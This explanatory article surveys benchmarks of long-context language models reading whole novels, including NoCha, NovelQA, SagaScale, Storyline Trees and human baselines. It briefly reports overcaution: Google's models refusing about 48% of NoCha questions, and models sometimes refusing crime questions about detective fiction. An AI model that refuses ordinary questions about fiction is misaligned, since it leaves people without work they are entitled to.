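A story stayed in the collection only if none of the six models showed any memory of it. Reviewers checked every suspicious result by hand and found causes other than memory, such as names that are easy to guess. Stories also stayed in when a model predicted the ending from the conventions of the genre. A reading test has to exclude such guesses too, so even new stories need a closed-book check.

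## How well do current systems follow a whole novel?

In 2024, language models were far worse than people at judging claims about novels, even when given the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues measured the difference with NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Sixty-three of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, and four are classics. They average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000. Most of the claims were written by 23 people who had read the books by choice, though about 30% of the pairs include a claim that a language model drafted.

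NoCha's leaderboard page shows a pair of claims about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character named Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison. A reader who missed this might expect someone with her skills to succeed.

As with the paired claims of Pham and colleagues, a model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on single claims, and giving the same answer every time scores zero. Pairs also catch some answers that are right for a bad reason. A model that wrongly treated the key as absent from the book would reject the false claim, but also the true one.

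Other readers of six of the books judged 152 claims, and 148 of their answers (97.4%) matched the intended ones. The models were scored on pairs of claims, and the readers would get about 95% of pairs right if their mistakes fell at random. GPT-4o, the best model, got 55.8% of pairs right, which on the same assumption corresponds to about 75% of single claims. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, and all five open models scored below chance. Each model judged only the books that fit in its context window, and Google's two models refused to answer in about 48% of cases. The six commercial models still ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs that all of them judged.

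Karpinska and colleagues also had readers classify 121 pairs by how much of the book a person needs to judge them. One or two sentences were enough for 12%, a longer passage was enough for 40%, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed only a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book. The first average is rough because it covers only about 15 pairs.

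Models that scored high at finding one planted sentence did much worse on NoCha. GPT-4 Turbo found such a sentence 100% of the time in a text of 128,000 tokens but got 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right. Command R, an open model, scored 98% on the planted-sentence test and at most 22.5% on NoCha. A planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, whereas a novel's main characters and objects appear throughout.

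Two other results suggest that even the pair scores overstate how well the models understood the novels. The models often gave inaccurate explanations for correct verdicts. They also did substantially worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds, where general knowledge is less useful.

All of these models are now old. According to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the test gained 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024, and its maintainers add newer models to the leaderboard. Later tests give a better idea of what has changed.

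### Whole novels since 2024

The best models now correctly answer nearly all multiple-choice questions about a novel's plot. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* tested models on 100 such questions from ∞Bench, about novels of up to 128,000 words with the main names changed. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answered 97% correctly, and the weakest model, the small GPT-4.1 nano, answered 72%. The models may have answered some questions from memory, since changing the names doesn't disguise a famous novel well.

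NovelQA is harder, partly by design. Half of its questions follow templates that Wang and colleagues wrote after testing which questions language models got wrong, such as those about details that don't matter to the main theme. Students of English literature filled in the templates and added questions of their own about novels they knew well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 version of the paper, scored 77.9% when it had four options to choose from and 62.3% when it had to write the answer. Students who had read the novels scored 97% and 90%.

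SagaScale has longer books and newer models. Du and colleagues produced its questions almost automatically:

1. A program collects plot sections from each novel's page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike.
2. A language model receives one of these sections along with related passages of the novel, and writes questions and answers.
3. A second model searches the web for each answer, and only questions with a confirmed answer stay.
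4. A program drops questions whose key terms get very few search results.
5. Four strong models try to answer without the book. If any of them succeeds, the question goes.

These steps reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124, with most removed in the last step. Without the book, no model scored above 11.7% on the remaining questions, so high scores are good evidence that a model used the text. Du and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%.

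The table shows accuracy for the models with a one-million-token context window, which can hold every novel in the test. The first two columns are for results with search, one using a single search that retrieves three chunks and the other using repeated searches.

| Model | Three chunks | Repeated search | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
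| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |

Four of the five models did much better when given the whole novel. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing, so a large context window doesn't guarantee that a model can use what is in it. Most of these models also did worse as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same up to a million tokens. In 2024, no model in NoCha came close to this, though SagaScale's questions come from plot summaries, while NoCha's come from readers and involve telling apart two nearly identical claims.

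### Consistency between chapters and whole books

Hamilton (2026) reports in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out in early 2025. They read forty novels from Project Gutenberg and had to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

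Writing reference answers for whole novels would have cost too much, so each model also did the tasks one chapter at a time, and a program combined the results. The score measures how closely the model's answer for the whole book matches this combined answer. The test therefore measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a model could score well with wrong answers. It could also lose marks for sensibly judging different events important once it knows the ending.

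All the models did about equally well on novels below 64,000 tokens and worse on longer ones. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent. Scores for summaries and locations fell more than scores for time estimates. But the time estimates are weak evidence of reading, because the models did just as well on them when given only the title and the author's name. Without the text, the summary scores fell by about a third and the location scores fell almost to zero. Locations are therefore the best measure of the three, and no model did well on them. The location task resembles the boxes test, but the models have to follow a whole cast of characters through an average of 27 chapters.

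The conclusion about 64,000 tokens doesn't necessarily apply to stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held steady on SagaScale, was not among the seven.

### Where whole-text reading and search go wrong

NoCha also compares giving a model the whole book with giving it only excerpts found by search. GPT-4o got 55.8% of the claim pairs right with the whole book, 49.7% with the 50 excerpts that best matched a claim's wording, and 28.2%, barely above chance, with five excerpts. Fifty excerpts can amount to 39% of a book, so search came close to whole-book reading only when it returned much of the text.

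Some novels are too long for a model's context window. Wang and colleagues cut off the end of such novels for NovelQA, while Du and colleagues counted every question about them as a failure for SagaScale. That is why Claude Opus 4, whose window holds 200,000 tokens, scored only about 14% on SagaScale with whole novels. On the questions whose novels did fit, models scored on average 10.9 points higher with the whole text than with three chunks, and 4.4 points higher than with repeated search.

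Even when a novel fits in a model's context window, the position of the evidence affects accuracy. In an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that models answered better when the evidence was in the first 100,000 tokens. In novels under 100,000 tokens, three of the four models they analysed did worst on evidence in the middle. In longer novels, accuracy generally declined for evidence towards the end of the book. On SagaScale, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also often failed to put the answer in the required format after reading a long novel, although they had no such trouble with short texts.

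Repeated search fixes many of the failures of a single search, but the model has to decide when it has found enough. Models that tended to give a wrong answer rather than admit that their three chunks were insufficient also tended to do worse at repeated search. Du and colleagues think these models stop searching too early. Accuracy also fell as the number of searches rose, perhaps because the questions were harder or because irrelevant chunks had piled up.

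### Giving the model a map of the story

A search by similarity treats a novel as a heap of unconnected passages. *Storyline Trees* adds an outline of the plot that tells the model where to look. The method has two stages, and the first takes place before anyone asks a question:

1. A language model divides each chapter into scenes, which are stretches with the same time, place and focus. It gives each scene a title, a synopsis and a note on its significance.
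2. The model reads all the scene descriptions in order and names the main storylines of the novel.
3. It divides these into narrower storylines, then divides those again, until the tree has four levels.

There is also a bottom-up version, which works like RAPTOR but starts from scenes.

To answer a question, the system first finds the 20 scenes most similar to it. The model reads these scenes and the tree, then either answers or picks a storyline. The title of that storyline becomes the next search query, which retrieves as many as 20 more scenes, and this can continue for up to ten rounds. The model uses the tree only to choose where to search and reads the original text of the scenes, so a poor summary can lead it to the wrong scenes but doesn't replace the evidence.

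The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-235B, an open model from July 2025, on three tests. DetectiveQA contains questions about clues, motives, timelines and relationships in detective novels. The models had no answer options to choose from, even on tests that normally include them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole novel, cut to fit the window | 33.7% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
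| Several agents that each read a part and share findings | 38.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| Bottom-up tree | 39.6% | 59.4% | 67.7% |
| Top-down tree | 40.3% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

The top-down tree scored 7 to 9 points higher than giving the model the whole text, but only one or two points higher than the agents. Much of the gain comes from searching several times. With a smaller Qwen3 model, repeated search through the same scenes without a tree scored 50.4% on NovelQA, and adding the tree raised this to 51.5%. The tree helped more on LiteraryQA, raising the score from 53.3% to 59.5%. Fetching 200 scenes at once instead of 20 didn't help, so the amount of text retrieved was not the problem.

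These results seem to contradict SagaScale, where giving models the whole novel worked better than search. The most likely explanation is that the models differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made good use of very long texts, and Qwen3 probably used them less well. *Storyline Trees* didn't test its method with a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the trees would help the models that handle long texts best. The trees also take more computation to prepare, since the model must run at least once for every chapter, though one tree can serve any number of questions about the book.

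### Newer models, but only excerpts

Models from 2026 appear mostly in tests of search methods. STAGE has 5,010 questions about 151 film scripts, 109 in English and 42 in Chinese. The questions cover characters, scenes, the order of events, causes, relationships and the progress of the plot. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* compared six search methods on STAGE. The paper's own method records the story's characters and how they change, links events into episodes and storylines, and lets the model use these records along with the text.

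In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, GPT-5.5 got 62.2% with ordinary search, 69.8% with the paper's method, and between 40.2% and 51.2% with four other methods. Three of those four organise the text as a network of linked people and things. Such networks show who is connected with whom but, the paper argues, not what part a passage plays in the story. A search for the reason behind a decision may find the scene in which a character decides but miss the earlier conversation that caused it. The paper's own method sometimes confuses the immediate trigger of an event with a more striking later consequence.

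With the same method, Qwen3-235B scored 70.1%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 69.8%, which suggests that the retrieved text limits the score more than the model does. The scripts average under 28,000 words (or characters, for the Chinese ones), so a current model could read a whole script. The comparison didn't test this, so the 69.8% doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 follows a film.

*Narrative World Model* (2026), which builds a memory of a long work of fiction for its writer, is a clearer case. The table shows how accurately two newer models answered its 176 questions, depending on what text they received.

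| Text given to the model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an ordinary search | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Result of a search through the paper's story graph | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| The chapter with the answer | 100% | 99.4% |

When given the right chapter, Claude answered every question and Gemini missed only one. When an ordinary search chose the text, both failed on more than four fifths of the questions. Claude's perfect score is less impressive because the same model had vetted the questions, but Gemini's result suggests that other models can answer them too. If a single chapter is enough, though, the test can't show whether a model connects events from distant parts of a book.

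### Which questions remain hard?

NovelQA's breakdown by question type gives the most detailed answer. The table compares GPT-4, which read the novels (cut to fit) in 2024, with the smaller Qwen3 model, which used a top-down storyline tree in 2026. Both had to write their answers.

| What the question asks about | Share of questions | GPT-4, novel | Qwen3-30B, storyline tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 26% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
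| Character | 18% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Setting | 11% | 57.4% | 66.5% |
| Meaning of a phrase or passage | 16% | 32.4% | 54.1% |
| Relationships | 7% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| How many times something happens | 20% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Extent in time or space | 1% | 18.2% | 9.7% |

Different judges scored the two columns, so small differences between them don't mean much, and the last row is based on only 34 questions. The results are still large enough to conclude that questions about meaning became much easier but counting questions did not.

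Counting is hard for a search-based system because it has to find every occurrence, and missing one makes the answer wrong. Storylines don't help much either, since a summary leaves out repetitions. Some counting questions also test little understanding, because an ordinary text search can count a phrase's occurrences exactly. Counting how often a character runs away, however, requires reading.

Counting also affects the common conclusion that models struggle to combine evidence from several places in a novel. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 32.8% of questions that require this, compared with 63.9% of those that need evidence from only one place. But more than half of the first group are counting questions. Without them, GPT-4's score would be about 48%, so counting explains roughly half of the gap, and difficulty combining evidence explains the rest.

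Questions about relationships between characters also stayed hard. *Storyline Trees* suggests that these relationships depend on small signs in particular scenes, which a plot outline doesn't record. No method in its table scored above 40.3% on detective novels. Detective novelists scatter and disguise the clues, so neither similarity to the question nor prominence in the plot is a reliable way to find them. A few failures may have nothing to do with reading. The instructions in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) remind the model that DetectiveQA is only fiction and that it needn't worry about the risks, presumably because models sometimes refuse questions about crimes.

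Judging whether something fits the whole book is harder than finding a fact in it. *PRELUDE* gives the model an invented prequel about one of a novel's characters and asks if it is consistent with the book. The novel never mentions the prequel's events, so there is no matching sentence to find, and 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the story. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether a model can spot invented content in summaries of novels. InternLM2.5-20B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on faulty summaries) of 54.5% on texts of 16,000 tokens and 48.0% on texts of 100,000, where guessing gives 50%. It is a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models.

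The best models have nearly solved the easiest types, which are multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels up to 128,000 words and questions about a single chapter that they are given. Written answers about plot and character in very long novels fall between these and the hard types. The highest score on SagaScale, which tests such answers, is 79.6%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Newer models may well do better, including on the hard types.

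### Comparisons with people

There are few human scores for whole novels, and they are old. NoCha's 97.4% comes from readers of six books. NovelQA's 90% and 97% come from literature students who answered 100 questions about five novels they had already read. Both groups knew the books well, so their scores represent careful readers, not people in general.

Du and colleagues compare the models on SagaScale only with one another, *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* does the same on STAGE, and Hamilton had no human answers, so it is unclear how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.6% is below what a person would score. Finding out would take readers a long time. At 250 words a minute, an average NoCha book takes about six and a half hours to read, and SagaScale's novels are about twice as long.

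*LongBench v2*, a recent test that does include people, has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents of many kinds, including conversations and computer code. Its human experts could search the document but had only 15 minutes per question, and they scored 53.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.3%. Nobody can read 100,000 words in 15 minutes, so the experts had to find the relevant parts and answer from those, much like a retrieve-then-read system. The result shows that the model does better than experts working under this time limit, but it can't be compared with the scores of people who had finished the book.
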